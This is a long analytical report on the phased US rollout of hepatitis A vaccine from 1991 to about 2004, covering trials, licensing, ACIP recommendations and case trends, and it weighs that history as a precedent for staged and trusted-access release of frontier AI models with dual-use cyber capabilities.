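# The phased rollout of hepatitis A vaccine as a precedent for staged release of high-risk AI capabilities

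## What is being compared: a vaccine introduced in phases and an AI model released in stages

Hepatitis A is a contagious liver infection, and a vaccine against it has been sold in the United States since 1995. Over the next 25 years, official advice on who should have the vaccine widened in steps, from people at high risk to all young children and then to older children who had missed it. Some AI companies now release their most capable models in a way that looks similar. A small group of users gets the model, or its riskier functions, first, and the group may grow later. Whether the vaccine's history is a useful guide to releasing AI depends a good deal on why each was phased.

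### Hepatitis A and the part children play in it

The hepatitis A virus (HAV) spreads by the faecal-oral route, meaning that it leaves the body in stool and enters the next person by mouth, through close contact or contaminated food or water. Illness begins about 28 days after infection on average. It usually lasts less than two months, but 10% to 15% of people with symptoms have a prolonged or relapsing illness of up to six months, according to *Clinical Overview of Hepatitis A* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Typical symptoms are fever, nausea, dark urine and jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes. Unlike other forms of hepatitis, hepatitis A never becomes chronic. It seldom kills, but the risk rises with age. When the vaccine was new, about 0.3% of all reported cases were fatal, compared with 1.8% of reported cases in people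 over 50.

The virus is hard to contain because people pass it on before they know they have it. Adults are most infectious in the two weeks before jaundice appears. About 70% of infections in children under six produce no symptoms, and children can shed the virus for longer than adults, sometimes for months. These figures come from CDC's *Prevention of Hepatitis A Through Active or Passive Immunization*, the advice that accompanied the vaccine's arrival in 1996. It also describes how outbreaks in day care centres were often noticed only when parents fell ill. In a California study of adults who had caught hepatitis A from an unknown source, 25% of their symptom-free contacts under six had the antibodies that mark a recent infection.

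US doctors and laboratories reported 26,796 cases of hepatitis A in 1994, but CDC estimated 80,000 cases of illness and 134,000 infections after correcting for unreported and symptomless infections. This implies that about 54,000 people caught the virus without falling ill.

Other features of the virus made it a good target for a vaccine. Humans are its only natural reservoir, nobody carries it for life, and one infection leaves a person permanently immune. In 1996 officials hoped for eventual eradication. That has not happened, but the disease is now much rarer. CDC's *Chapter 3* gives 1,648 reported cases for 2023, or 0.5 per 100,000 people, and an estimated 3,300 infections. Rates were highest among children aged 5 to 14 in the mid-1990s, but by 2023 they were highest among people in their thirties and lowest among children under ten.

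### Permission to sell a vaccine, and advice on who should get it

Two federal agencies make separate decisions about a vaccine before it reaches the American public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on licensure, which is permission to sell the vaccine for stated ages and uses. Its staff examine the manufacturer's trial results and production data, inspect the factories, and grant a licence if the benefits outweigh the risks when people use the vaccine as intended. They do not consider cost. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then decides on a recommendation, which is official advice on who should receive the licensed vaccine. As Meissner, Farizo and colleagues explain in *Understanding FDA-Approved Labeling and CDC Recommendations for Use of Vaccines*, the CDC considers cost, how common the disease is, how much vaccine is available and whether the public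 will accept it.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of up to 19 voting members, nearly all of them specialists, advises the CDC on vaccines. Small work groups start reviewing the evidence on a new vaccine before the FDA has licensed it. The full committee votes in public afterwards, and its recommendation becomes federal policy only if the CDC's director adopts it. An adopted recommendation is still advice, but it has financial and legal effects. *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists some of them: the committee decides which vaccines a federal programme supplies free to eligible children, and several health insurance laws and many state school vaccination rules refer to its recommendations.

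A vaccine recommendation can be broader or narrower than the licence. The CDC advises a whooping cough booster in every pregnancy to protect the newborn, although the FDA had not approved any such vaccine for that purpose when Meissner and colleagues wrote. The CDC also advised against a nasal-spray flu vaccine for two winters, from 2016 to 2018, while the FDA judged that its benefits still outweighed its risks. For hepatitis A, the recommendation was at first narrower than the licences. The 1996 licences covered everyone aged two and over, but the recommendation covered a much shorter list of people. Someone who was not on the list could still have the vaccine, but without an official recommendation, and they might have had to pay for it themselves.

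This system is currently stalled. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the health secretary's new appointments to ACIP in March 2026, and that a government lawyer argued at an appeal hearing in October that the ruling was keeping the committee from meeting. Rochelle Walensky, a professor of medicine at Harvard, gave a similar account in November in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

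### Releasing an AI model in stages

The AI side of the comparison has its own vocabulary, and people use some of it loosely.

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which the company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Policy partly determines which models count as frontier models. A 2026 US executive order, summarised in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, requires agencies to build a classified set of tests for deciding when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".

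A *dual-use capability* is an ability that is useful for both defense and attack. The standard example is finding flaws in software, since whoever finds a flaw can repair it or break in through it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, treats dual use as the overlap between offensive and defensive capabilities. This overlap makes release difficult because a developer cannot simply remove the dangerous part and release the rest.

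*Staged release* means making a model, or its riskier functions, available to successive groups or in successive versions. OpenAI staged its language model GPT-2 by version in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. Most leading models now stay on the developer's own computers and customers send requests to them over the internet, so staging now usually concerns who may use the model and for what. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that developers usually start with a small, selected set of users and then widen access. If something goes wrong, the developer can update or shut down every running copy.

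*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives that ability to change course as a key reason for staging. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) instead recommends staging because it gives everyone else more time to prepare. When defenders are preparing for attackers, the time between one side getting a capability and the other getting an equivalent is a *head start*. Some writers call it an adaptation buffer.

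All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight model* because its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, are public. The image generator Stable Diffusion became open-weight earlier than planned in 2022, when its weights leaked 12 days after its developer began offering supervised access. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that users can more easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release.

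*Trusted access* means giving verified users functions that the developer refuses to everyone else. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for working attack code against a published software flaw. The model declines the request from an ordinary user but fulfils it for a vetted defender who needs to check a repair. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the programme as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who is using them. Trusted access can be an early stage of a wider release or a permanent arrangement. In both cases it is stricter than a vaccine recommendation, because people outside the approved group are refused the function if they ask for it.

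### Three reasons for going in phases

There are at least three reasons to release something in phases, and it is easy to run them together.

**The product may harm the people who receive it.** According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, vaccine makers test on animals, then adults and eventually children. A hidden fault therefore reaches few people before someone notices it. Releasing an AI model gradually can limit harm in the same way, since a flaw does less damage among a few hundred users than among millions. A phase meant to limit this harm should end when there is enough evidence of safety.

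**The people in most danger should come first.** Sometimes this is because supplies are short. In December 2020, ACIP advised giving the first Covid-19 vaccines to health care staff and residents of long-term care homes because there were not enough doses for everyone. The same order can make sense without a shortage if some people benefit much more than others. In the 1990s, a traveller from a rich country to a poorer one who had not had protective antibody injections had a 3 to 5 in 1,000 chance of catching hepatitis A for each month of the stay, which made vaccination easy to justify. A phase of this kind ends when it becomes worth reaching the next group too.

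**Recipients may use the product to harm others.** This is hardly a concern with a vaccine made from inactivated virus, but it was the main worry with Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic first gave the model to a fixed set of companies under the name Project Glasswing. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says the purpose was to keep it away from bad actors while important firms found and patched their own weaknesses. The R Street Institute likewise reports that Anthropic presents the tiered rollout as a way to keep the model from cyberattackers. Such a phase ends when the likely victims have protected themselves or when attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere, whichever comes first. Just Security expected rival companies to develop similar abilities and concluded that restricting release "only buys time".

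The US introduced hepatitis A vaccine in phases mainly to serve those in most danger first. CDC advised vaccinating travellers and others at high risk to protect them as individuals, and expected little effect on national disease rates because most cases occurred in other people. A lack of data also held the programme back. Officials already thought that routine vaccination of small children would control the disease best, and they described the 1996 advice as an "interim strategy". But the vaccine had no licence for children under two, and there were too few data on the right dose and timing for them. This second reason belongs more with the worry about harming, or at least failing, the people who receive a product.

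Developers restrict access to AI models mainly because they fear misuse. Their motives are mixed here too, since the organisations that got Mythos early included companies whose software many others rely on, and which therefore had the most to fix. The central question about the comparison is how much the difference in motives matters, and the answer depends on the details of both histories.

### What the vaccine record would have to show

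Nobody seems to have published an argument that uses the hepatitis A vaccine as a model for releasing AI, and the comparison has no standing in public health or AI. This report draws it from two separate records, one from public health agencies and the other mostly from AI developers and the people who study them.

The closest published analogy uses Covid-19. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) liken restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure the disease. The "vaccine" in their analogy is a set of defensive tools that people build with AI during that time, such as tools for patching software, and they want the most vulnerable organisations to be among the first to get them. They cite China as a warning. It kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones, too few of its elderly took them,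 and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. In the hepatitis A comparison, the vaccine has to stand for the AI model itself, which is a more awkward fit because a dual-use model can both cause harm and protect against it.

The hepatitis A rollout would support staged AI release if the phasing itself helped, either because starting with some groups gave a better result than recommending the vaccine to every eligible person at once, or because officials learned something in the early phases that improved the later ones. A fall in hepatitis A after 1996 would not be enough to show this, because a good vaccine lowers disease however officials introduce it. One would also have to weigh any benefit of phasing against the illnesses among people the advice did not yet cover.

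Whatever made the phased vaccine rollout beneficial would then need a counterpart in AI. If the vaccine's history shows that starting with the people at highest risk is beneficial, that could help decide whether a hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software should get a defensive tool first. It would provide little evidence about whether withholding a model from everyone else prevents attacks. Supporting that claim would require a case in which withholding the vaccine from some people protected others from them.

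A more modest claim, which is easier to support, is that the vaccine rollout is a precedent for a way of making decisions. This would hold if the record shows that officials stated the purpose of each phase, measured what happened, and widened their advice because of the results. AI developers or governments could then use the same method even if their reasons for caution were quite different.

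## The trials and the first licences in Europe and the United States, 1991 to 1996

Ireland and Britain had a hepatitis A vaccine almost three years before the United States did. Havrix, made by SmithKline Beecham, arrived in both countries in April 1992, and the FDA licensed it in February 1995. The gap is relevant to AI because US officials could watch what happened while other countries used the vaccine.

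### From cell culture to a vaccine

Before the vaccine, the only medical protection was immune globulin, a preparation of antibodies from donated blood. It works quickly but wears off within three to five months, depending on the dose.

Developers needed a supply of virus to make a vaccine. Provost and Hilleman, two researchers at the drug company Merck, reported in 1979 that they had grown it in laboratory cells, and developers then followed the methods that had worked against polio, as Lewis recounts in *Hepatitis A virus*. US government laboratories did much of the work that followed. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) isolated a strain called HM-175 in the early 1980s, and SmithKline Beecham licensed NIH's inventions to make Havrix, according to NIH's *Havrix Waging War Against a Common Enemy* (2002). The US Army was also interested in a vaccine because it had recorded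 more than 180,000 cases of infectious hepatitis in the Second World War. It began human tests of a prototype in 1986 with eight volunteers, all of whom produced antibodies that could neutralise the virus, according to MIDRP's *Hepatitis A Vaccine*, a US military information paper.

The manufacturer of Havrix grows the virus in a line of human cells called MRC-5 and purifies it. Treatment with formalin, a solution of formaldehyde, then stops the virus from multiplying but leaves it recognisable to the immune system. Finally, the manufacturer binds the virus to an aluminium salt, which strengthens the immune response. Merck makes its rival vaccine, Vaqta, in much the same way.

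The strength of a dose depends on how much viral material, or antigen, it contains. SmithKline Beecham compared its vaccine with a standard using a laboratory test called an ELISA and gave the result in ELISA units. The first US licence specified 1,440 units for an adult and 360 for a child. Merck uses its own units, so the two companies' numbers are not comparable.

Researchers also measure the antibodies in a vaccinated person's blood, in milli-international units per millilitre (mIU/mL). Most Havrix studies counted anything above 20 as protective. Nobody had established the true minimum, but people given immune globulin seemed to be protected at levels that low. The FDA's *Summary for Basis of Approval* gives an average of 466 in adults one month after a single dose of Havrix. In another study, people given two and a half to five times the standard dose of immune globulin averaged 77 after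 a month.

The vaccine also protected chimpanzees. When researchers injected live virus into their veins, vaccinated animals stayed well and showed almost no sign of infection. Chimpanzees that had received antibodies from vaccinated people became infected but did not fall ill. The vaccinated animals shed no detectable virus, so the FDA's reviewers thought that vaccinated people would probably not infect others, which later mattered a great deal for vaccinating children.

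### Europe's first licences

Gust (1990), in *Design of hepatitis A vaccines*, expected the first licences within two years if human studies confirmed the animal results, which was about right. In *Havrix Vaccine*, the Irish medicines regulator (HPRA) dates one licence to 17 April 1992, and it lists a second from 22 April. *Prevention and control of hepatitis A*, an article in a British drug bulletin, dates the vaccine's introduction in Britain to the same month.

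Another country may have approved a vaccine slightly before these did, and some accounts put the first European approval in 1991. Scholarly reviews favour 1992, however. *Hepatitis Vaccines*, a 2025 review, gives that year for Havrix, and *Development, Production, and Postmarketing Surveillance of Hepatitis A Vaccines in China* reports that several countries licensed hepatitis A vaccines in 1992. Some later dates refer to a particular strength of the vaccine. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, dates the 1,440-unit adult dose to 1993, while WHO's *Public Assessment Summary Report* dates Belgium's licence for that dose to November 1994. Most of the early adult studies had used a 720-unit dose.

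Ireland and Britain licensed the vaccine before either of the two main efficacy trials was published. The report of the first trial appeared in August 1992 and described the efficacy of inactivated hepatitis A vaccine before that trial as "yet to be established". The second trial began in January 1991 and its controlled phase lasted 532 days, so it was still running in April 1992. Regulators may have seen interim results in confidence, but the published case for the vaccine rested mainly on antibody levels, animal experiments and safety data, which seems to have been enough. Inferring protection from antibody levels was fairly safe, because decades of immune globulin use had shown that antibodies in the blood prevent the disease.

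### The trials in Monroe and Thailand

Werzberger and colleagues tested Merck's vaccine in a Hasidic Jewish community in Monroe, New York, that had recurrent outbreaks (*A controlled trial of a formalin-inactivated hepatitis A vaccine in healthy children*, 1992). At the start of a summer outbreak, they enrolled 1,037 children aged 2 to 16 who had no antibodies to the virus. They randomly assigned 519 to a single injection of vaccine and 518 to a placebo, and neither the children nor the investigators knew who had received which.

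The main analysis covered only illnesses that began at least 50 days after the injection. Hepatitis A can take that long to appear, so a child who fell ill sooner might have caught it before being vaccinated. From day 50 there were 25 cases in the placebo group and none in the vaccine group. Before day 21, seven vaccinated children and three in the placebo group fell ill. After that there were no cases among vaccinated children and 34 in the placebo group. The vaccine apparently came too late for children who were already well into the incubation period, but CDC thought the abrupt end to cases among vaccinated children might mean it could also stop some very recent infections.

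The measured efficacy was 100%, but the trial recorded only 25 cases, all in the placebo group. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts has a lower end of 84%. If the vaccine had cut a child's risk by only that much, all 25 cases would still have fallen in the placebo group about one time in 40. The trial followed children for only 103 days on average.

The second trial was much larger. Innis, Snitbhan, Kunasol and colleagues (1994), in *Protection against hepatitis A by an inactivated vaccine*, tested Havrix in 40,119 children aged 1 to 16 at 148 Thai primary schools. It needed that many children because sanitation was improving and the virus was spreading less than the planners had expected. Half the children received Havrix at the start, after one month and after a year. The others received a hepatitis B vaccine on the same schedule, and the groups swapped vaccines after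 18 months.

To find cases, the investigators followed up school absences of two days or more. A child counted as a case if they had symptoms, a raised level of a liver enzyme, and IgM, a type of antibody that normally signals a recent infection. Of 6,976 episodes of illness, 40 were hepatitis A, 38 of them in the control group. Before the one-year booster, there were 2 cases among children given Havrix and 32 among the controls, an efficacy of 94% (95% confidence interval 79% to 99%). Including the period after the booster, efficacy was 95% (82% to 99%). Both cases in the Havrix group were brief and mild.

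The FDA's reviewers counted the same 2 and 32 cases and calculated a slightly narrower interval, 83% to 98%. They were less sure about the IgM test. A vaccinated child's immune system might respond to a real infection as a repeat exposure and produce little or no IgM. The test would then miss infections mainly in the vaccine group and make the vaccine look better than it was. There was some reason to worry, because similar numbers of ill children in both groups had raised liver enzymes. Further data suggested that up to three more vaccinated children might have had hepatitis A. Counting all three gives 5 cases against 32, an efficacy of 84%, which is still good. The doubtful cases were also extremely mild.

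### The American licences

The FDA put the data before its vaccine advisers on 28 January 1994. Accounts of the meeting differ. BioWorld, relaying the company's version, reported that the committee debated the diagnostic test, agreed that the Thai results supported efficacy, and did not consider whether to approve the vaccine. Antiviral Agents Bulletin's *FDA Approves Hepatitis A Virus Vaccine* (1995) reported that the committee recommended approval. The FDA issued the licence about a year later. By then, according to The Medical Letter's *Hepatitis A Vaccine*, Havrix was licensed in more than 40 countries, including Canada. Critics of the FDA were already citing the vaccine as a case of needless delay.

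The FDA licensed the vaccine for everyone aged two and over, although both efficacy trials had enrolled only children. For adults it relied on antibody levels, as European regulators seem to have done for everyone. The main evidence for the adult dose came from three studies with 494 volunteers. Among those tested a month after one injection, 98.9% had reached the antibody threshold of 20 mIU/mL.

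Adults were also likely to be among the first users. The earliest official US advice, CDC's *Licensure of Inactivated Hepatitis A Vaccine and Recommendations for Use*, concerned international travellers. It recommended either the vaccine or immune globulin for anyone without immunity who was going to a country where hepatitis A was fairly common, and preferred the vaccine for frequent or long visits. People leaving within four weeks of their first dose needed both, because the vaccine might not protect them in time. The potential market was large, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaccine to Prevent Hepatitis A Receives Approval From FDA* reported that an estimated 24 million Americans would visit affected areas that year.

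The FDA licensed Vaqta on 29 March 1996, also for ages two and over. In its licensing letter, the FDA (1996) recorded Merck's commitment to propose a post-launch study to look for rare side effects. The FDA lowered Vaqta's minimum age to 12 months in 2005 (FDA, *Product Approval Information*).

### What the United States gained by deciding later

The main gain was direct evidence that the vaccine prevented illness in children, including an estimate that held up despite the dispute over the diagnostic test. An American regulator deciding in April 1992 would have had to infer that protection from antibody data.

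Foreign use also gave the US a chance to learn about rare side effects, which trials are usually too small to detect. The FDA's safety review drew on trials involving more than 26,000 people. A side effect that affects one person in 100,000 would probably not have appeared among them. By the time of its 1996 advice, CDC estimated that 1.3 million people in Europe and Asia had received Havrix, and about 13 of them would have had such a side effect.

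Doctors had reported some serious illnesses after vaccination, including severe allergic reactions, multiple sclerosis and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. These reports do not show that the vaccine caused the illnesses, and about a third of the events occurred in people who had received other vaccines at the same time. For illnesses whose usual rate was known, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, officials found no higher rate among vaccinated people. This was only partly reassuring, because voluntary reporting misses cases and the usual rate was not known for several of the listed illnesses.

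The FDA probably didn't need all this experience to decide, since it licensed Vaqta with a much shorter record. About 9,200 people had received that vaccine in trials, and even by late 1996 only about 20,000 had received it commercially in the US and Germany. The FDA left part of the search for rare effects until after the licence. Separate regulators in Europe and the United States reached their decisions at different times, and the later one had more data. No one had arranged for Europeans to go first so that Americans could learn from them.

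The arrangement still worked as a cautious first phase should for one kind of risk, harm to the recipients. If Havrix had made some of them ill, their doctors might have told the manufacturer, and other countries could have found out. An AI developer can likewise learn about a model's faults from its first users, but it is much less likely to learn how attackers would use the model, because it has tried to exclude them.

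### What the delay cost

Before the vaccine, the United States reported roughly 22,000 to 36,000 hepatitis A cases a year. At that rate, roughly 60,000 to 100,000 cases would have been reported in the 34 months between April 1992 and February 1995. If 1994 was typical, including unreported illnesses would roughly triple that number. CDC also estimated that hepatitis A killed about 100 people a year.

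These numbers are an upper limit on the harm from the delay. An earlier licence would have prevented every case only if everyone at risk had been vaccinated immediately with a perfect vaccine, and no country was attempting anything like that.

A more realistic guess starts with international travellers, who were the first to be offered the vaccine. They made up only 4% to 6% of reported cases, or about 1,100 to 1,600 people in 1994, and most of them would probably have gone unvaccinated. Antiviral Agents Bulletin cited a 1994 survey in which just 2% of travellers had sought immune globulin, and its estimate of the company's sales assumed that 10% of Americans visiting affected areas would take Havrix. If a tenth of travellers had been vaccinated, and their risk was average for travellers, the vaccine would have directly prevented perhaps 100 to 150 reported cases a year, or under 1% of the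 national total.

This rough figure leaves out some benefits. Travellers who avoided infection would not have brought the virus home to their families. An earlier vaccine would also have eased the shortage of immune globulin in early 1995. The only US manufacturer was struggling to meet demand, and the military had nearly used up the available supply on soldiers bound for Haiti and the Middle East.

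The estimate would also be larger if officials had used an early licence to vaccinate children in places with repeated outbreaks, as they began to recommend in 1996. In Monroe, giving children a single dose each prevented at least 25 cases among about 500 of them in one summer. The harm from the delay therefore depends heavily on whom officials would have advised to get the vaccine. An earlier licence with advice only for travellers would have changed very little for most Americans.

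## High-risk groups and high-incidence states first: the US recommendations of 1996 and 1999

In 1996, ACIP published its first full advice on hepatitis A vaccine, recommending it for groups at unusual risk and for children in the communities where the disease was most common. In 1999, the committee extended its advice on children to whole states with high incidence.

### Whom ACIP chose in 1996, and why

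CDC's 1996 advice covered most of its adult groups because they were more likely than other people to catch the virus. Besides travellers, these included men who have sex with men, who had had repeated outbreaks in American, Canadian and Australian cities and whose infection rates in blood surveys were several times those of comparison groups. Drug users had also had outbreaks, although the share of hepatitis A patients who reported injecting drugs had dropped from between 10% and 19% in the late 1980s to under 3%. ACIP advised vaccinating drug users only where local data showed past or current outbreaks among them. People with clotting disorders such as haemophilia were included because they rely on products made from donated plasma, and contaminated batches had apparently caused several outbreaks in Europe and a few cases in the United States. ACIP also included the few people who worked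 with infected primates or handled the virus in laboratories.

ACIP included people with chronic liver disease because an infection was more likely to make their liver fail, although they were no more likely than anyone else to become infected.

The groups recommended for vaccination did not include health care workers, day care staff or food handlers. Surveys of the first two groups had found no substantial excess of past infections. Food handlers were also at only ordinary risk of catching hepatitis A, but they could infect customers, and a foodborne outbreak meant a great deal of work for the local health department. ACIP left local authorities and employers to decide whether vaccinating food handlers was worth the cost.

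The children on the list lived in what CDC called high-rate communities, which included Alaska Native villages, American Indian reservations, and some Hispanic and religious communities. Epidemics returned there every five to ten years and typically produced 700 to 1,000 reported cases per 100,000 people a year, compared with a national average of about 10. Between 30% and 40% of the children caught the virus before age five, and nearly everyone had caught it by early adulthood. ACIP advised vaccinating all children in these communities from age two, and vaccinating older children within five years. It suggested an upper age limit somewhere between 10 and 15, because most older people were already immune and vaccinated children would no longer infect the rest. Vaccinating travellers offered little of this indirect protection.

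ACIP was more hesitant about larger places with intermediate rates, mostly cities and counties where epidemics reached 50 to 200 cases per 100,000 a year. It said that vaccinating children there might help control outbreaks, but that nobody had yet established how well this worked.

### A plan that officials expected to do little nationally

CDC expected little national effect from vaccinating groups such as travellers, who made up only 4% to 6% of reported cases. Even a perfect vaccine given to every traveller would have directly prevented no more than that share. In outbreak years, drug users and men who have sex with men accounted for up to another 10% of cases. About half of all patients had no known source of infection, so vaccinating risk groups could not have reached most of them.

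Many of those unexplained cases probably came from small children. CDC's 1999 recommendations cite a study of adults who did not know how they had caught the virus, and 52% of their households included a child under six.

ACIP preferred routine vaccination of young children, but a lack of data on dose and timing for those under two was holding this plan back. One difficulty was that babies inherit antibodies from mothers who have had hepatitis A, and these antibodies weaken the response to the vaccine. In one study, researchers vaccinated babies at two, four and six months. At 15 months, babies whose mothers had antibodies had average antibody levels of 84 mIU/mL, compared with 231 for the others. In the first group, 93% were still above the usual threshold of 20, but their protection might wear off sooner because they started from a lower level.

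Despite the missing data, ACIP could have recommended the vaccine for every child at age two, because the licences already covered that age. In 2006, CDC described the obstacle as logistical, since a vaccine that doctors could not give before age two did not fit readily into the early childhood schedule. Starting at two would also have missed some of the spread, as later modelling put the highest infection rates among children under five. These were reasonable practical grounds for waiting, but CDC thought that vaccinating all young children at once would control the disease better than beginning with a few groups.

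### The evidence from community programmes

By the late 1990s, some places had vaccinated most of their children, with encouraging results. In one rural part of Alaska, an epidemic in 1992 and 1993 ended within four to eight weeks of a campaign that vaccinated about 80% of children and young adults. Because the virus has a long incubation period, cases would have kept appearing for about that long even if the campaign had stopped the spread almost at once. Several American Indian communities also halted outbreaks through rapid vaccination and then kept vaccinating young children. In 1999 CDC reported no further cases there. In Monroe, site of the first efficacy trial, continued vaccination of young children had prevented the outbreaks that officials expected in later years.

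In the high-rate communities where campaigns succeeded, typically 65% to 80% of preschool and school-age children received a first dose. Campaigns in intermediate-rate areas generally reached only 20% to 45% and had modest effects. Cases often fell only in the targeted age groups, which did not necessarily include most of the patients. In Memphis, for example, 52% of eligible children aged two to nine received one dose, and rates fell in that age group. Most places did not keep up routine vaccination after the outbreak. Campaigns among adult drug users and men who have sex with men were harder still, because they were expensive and people were difficult to reach.

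Apart from the Monroe trial, most of these programmes had no randomised comparison group, and health workers usually launched them during outbreaks. Hepatitis A epidemics also end without a vaccine, often after a year or two. The communities with high coverage were smaller and easier to define than the cities, and the disease there was concentrated among children. High coverage probably helped, but we can't conclude from this comparison that 70% was enough everywhere or that 40% was too little.

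Results from Butte County, California, later suggested that persistence mattered as well. In an early campaign there, about 37% of children aged two to twelve received one dose. The county kept vaccinating, and over a six-year project 66% of roughly 45,000 eligible children received at least one dose. Reported cases fell by 94%. That figure overstates the effect of vaccination, because the county was having an outbreak when vaccination began. But the county had only four cases in 2000, the fewest since it began keeping count in 1966, and the end of an outbreak would less easily explain a number that low.

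The 1996 advice also seems to have worked for many of the children it covered. Later surveys found that 50% to 80% of preschool and school-age American Indian and Alaska Native children had received the vaccine. Before vaccination, hepatitis A had been more than five times as common among American Indians and Alaska Natives as in other racial and ethnic groups. By 2000 their rate had fallen 97% since the start of the decade and was below the national average.

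### Why ACIP changed course in 1999

By 1999, officials had good reason to think that vaccinating children could suppress the disease locally, but little had changed nationally. The country reported 30,021 cases in 1997, more than in 1994, the last full year before the vaccine arrived, although one of its periodic epidemics had occurred in between. ACIP reviewed the data and concluded that continuing the 1996 advice would leave most of the populations with persistently high rates unvaccinated. The high-rate communities suffered badly, but they were small and accounted for only a small proportion of the country's cases.

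ACIP also had more evidence on safety by then. American civilians had received more than 6.5 million doses by the end of 1998, including 2.3 million pediatric doses. The national reporting system had received five reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome in vaccinated adults. That is about 0.2 cases per 100,000 people a year, below the normal rate of 0.5 to 2.4. Such reports miss some cases, but they gave ACIP no reason not to recommend the vaccine more widely.

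Officials therefore learned something from the early phase about safety and how to run a vaccination programme, but less about whom to vaccinate. The first list barely affected national rates, as they had predicted in 1996.

### Eleven states

ACIP based the new advice on average rates from 1987 to 1997. It recommended routine vaccination of children in states with at least 20 reported cases per 100,000 people a year, and asked states with 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 to consider it. Counties and communities above either threshold could qualify even if their state did not.

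Eleven states met the higher threshold. From highest rate to lowest, they were Arizona, Alaska, Oregon, New Mexico, Utah, Washington, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Idaho, Nevada and California. Another six were in the middle band: Missouri, Texas, Colorado, Arkansas, Montana and Wyoming. The table gives CDC's published figures for their shares of the population and of reported cases. The rates in the last column are calculated from those shares and the national average of 10.8.

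| Area | Share of US population | Share of reported cases | Approximate cases per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven states: vaccinate routinely | 22% | 50% | 25 |
| Six states: consider vaccinating | 12% | 18% | 16 |
| Rest of the country | 66% | 32% | 5 |

The eleven states had 22% of the population but half the reported cases, so a person there was about 3.5 times as likely to be a reported case as a person elsewhere (78 divided by 22). Excluding the six middle states from the comparison raises the ratio to nearly five.

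The 1999 target was much better than the 1996 list. Travellers to poorer countries each ran a high risk but had few of the country's cases as a group, while California alone had nearly a quarter of the cases even though an average child there ran a much smaller risk. A list of the people in most danger can therefore be very different from a list of the people whose protection would most reduce the total. A company deciding who gets a defensive AI tool first has a similar choice between the organisations that attackers are most likely to hit and those whose failure would expose many others.

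The threshold of 20 cases per 100,000 was somewhat arbitrary. California's average rate was exactly 20, and with a cutoff of 21 the routine recommendation would have covered about 27% of cases instead of 50%. CDC described 20 as about twice the national average of 10.8, but exactly double would be 21.6, and California, Nevada and Idaho had lower rates. Missouri missed the cutoff by one case per 100,000. Still, officials had to choose a cutoff, and a round number that included California was a sensible choice.

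ACIP could probably have identified much the same states in 1996. Nine of the eleven years of data predated 1996, and ACIP had already noted in its advice that year that rates were much higher in the West. The eleven states had been averaging about 13,700 reported cases a year, or roughly 41,000 over three years. An earlier recommendation would have prevented only some of these, and perhaps not many at first, since doctors need time to vaccinate enough children to slow the virus. But this three-year delay caused most of the harm from phasing the rollout, and probably did much more harm than the FDA's late licence did to travellers.

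### From advice to vaccinated children

The recommendation did not guarantee that children would be vaccinated. Oregon Health Division's *Hepatitis A* (1999), a bulletin for doctors, describes what happened next in one of the eleven states. Oregon had recorded 10,678 cases in ten years, with peaks every six to eight years. Its health officials supported the new advice enthusiastically, then asked who would pay for the vaccine. A federal programme would now supply it for children who were uninsured, American Indian or Alaska Native, or on the state's public health plan. A second source of federal money would not cover it. Other parents who used a public clinic should expect a charge, and few children were thought to have private insurance that would pay. Oregon schools did not require the vaccine either.

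Most states relied on similar voluntary measures, and coverage was patchy. A 2004 survey of children aged 24 to 35 months found that 54% had received a first dose in states where ACIP recommended routine vaccination, compared with 27% in states it had asked to consider vaccination and 2% elsewhere. These differences suggest that the wording of the advice greatly affected uptake, even though parents everywhere could ask for the same vaccine.

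### The fall in cases, and how much of it to credit to the vaccine

By 2004 reported cases had fallen to 5,683, or 1.9 per 100,000 people, the lowest rate ever recorded. CDC estimated that about 24,000 people actually became ill that year.

Much of the long-term decline in hepatitis A was not due to the vaccine. The highest rate on record was 28.9 per 100,000 in 1971, according to MDedge. By 1992, three years before the first US licence, the rate had fallen to 9.1. That drop was almost three-quarters of the total decline from 1971 to 2004, and CDC attributes the earlier decline mainly to better sanitation and living conditions. Hepatitis A also peaked every 10 to 15 years, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat after the mid-1990s epidemic even without the vaccine.

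Comparing the new low with earlier ones is one way to allow for the waves. *Incidence of hepatitis A in the United States* (2005) gives the two previous lows as 9.2 in 1983 and 9.1 in 1992. They were nine years apart, so another low might have been due around 2001, and they were so similar that the long decline seems to have stalled. *Change in Hepatitis A Seroprevalence among U.S. Children and Adolescents* reports an average rate of 10.7 from 1990 to 1997, and by 2003 the rate was 2.6. If the natural low would again have been about 9, the cycle explains only about a fifth of that fall. Vaccination could then account for up to four-fifths, although two earlier lows are weak evidence for this estimate.

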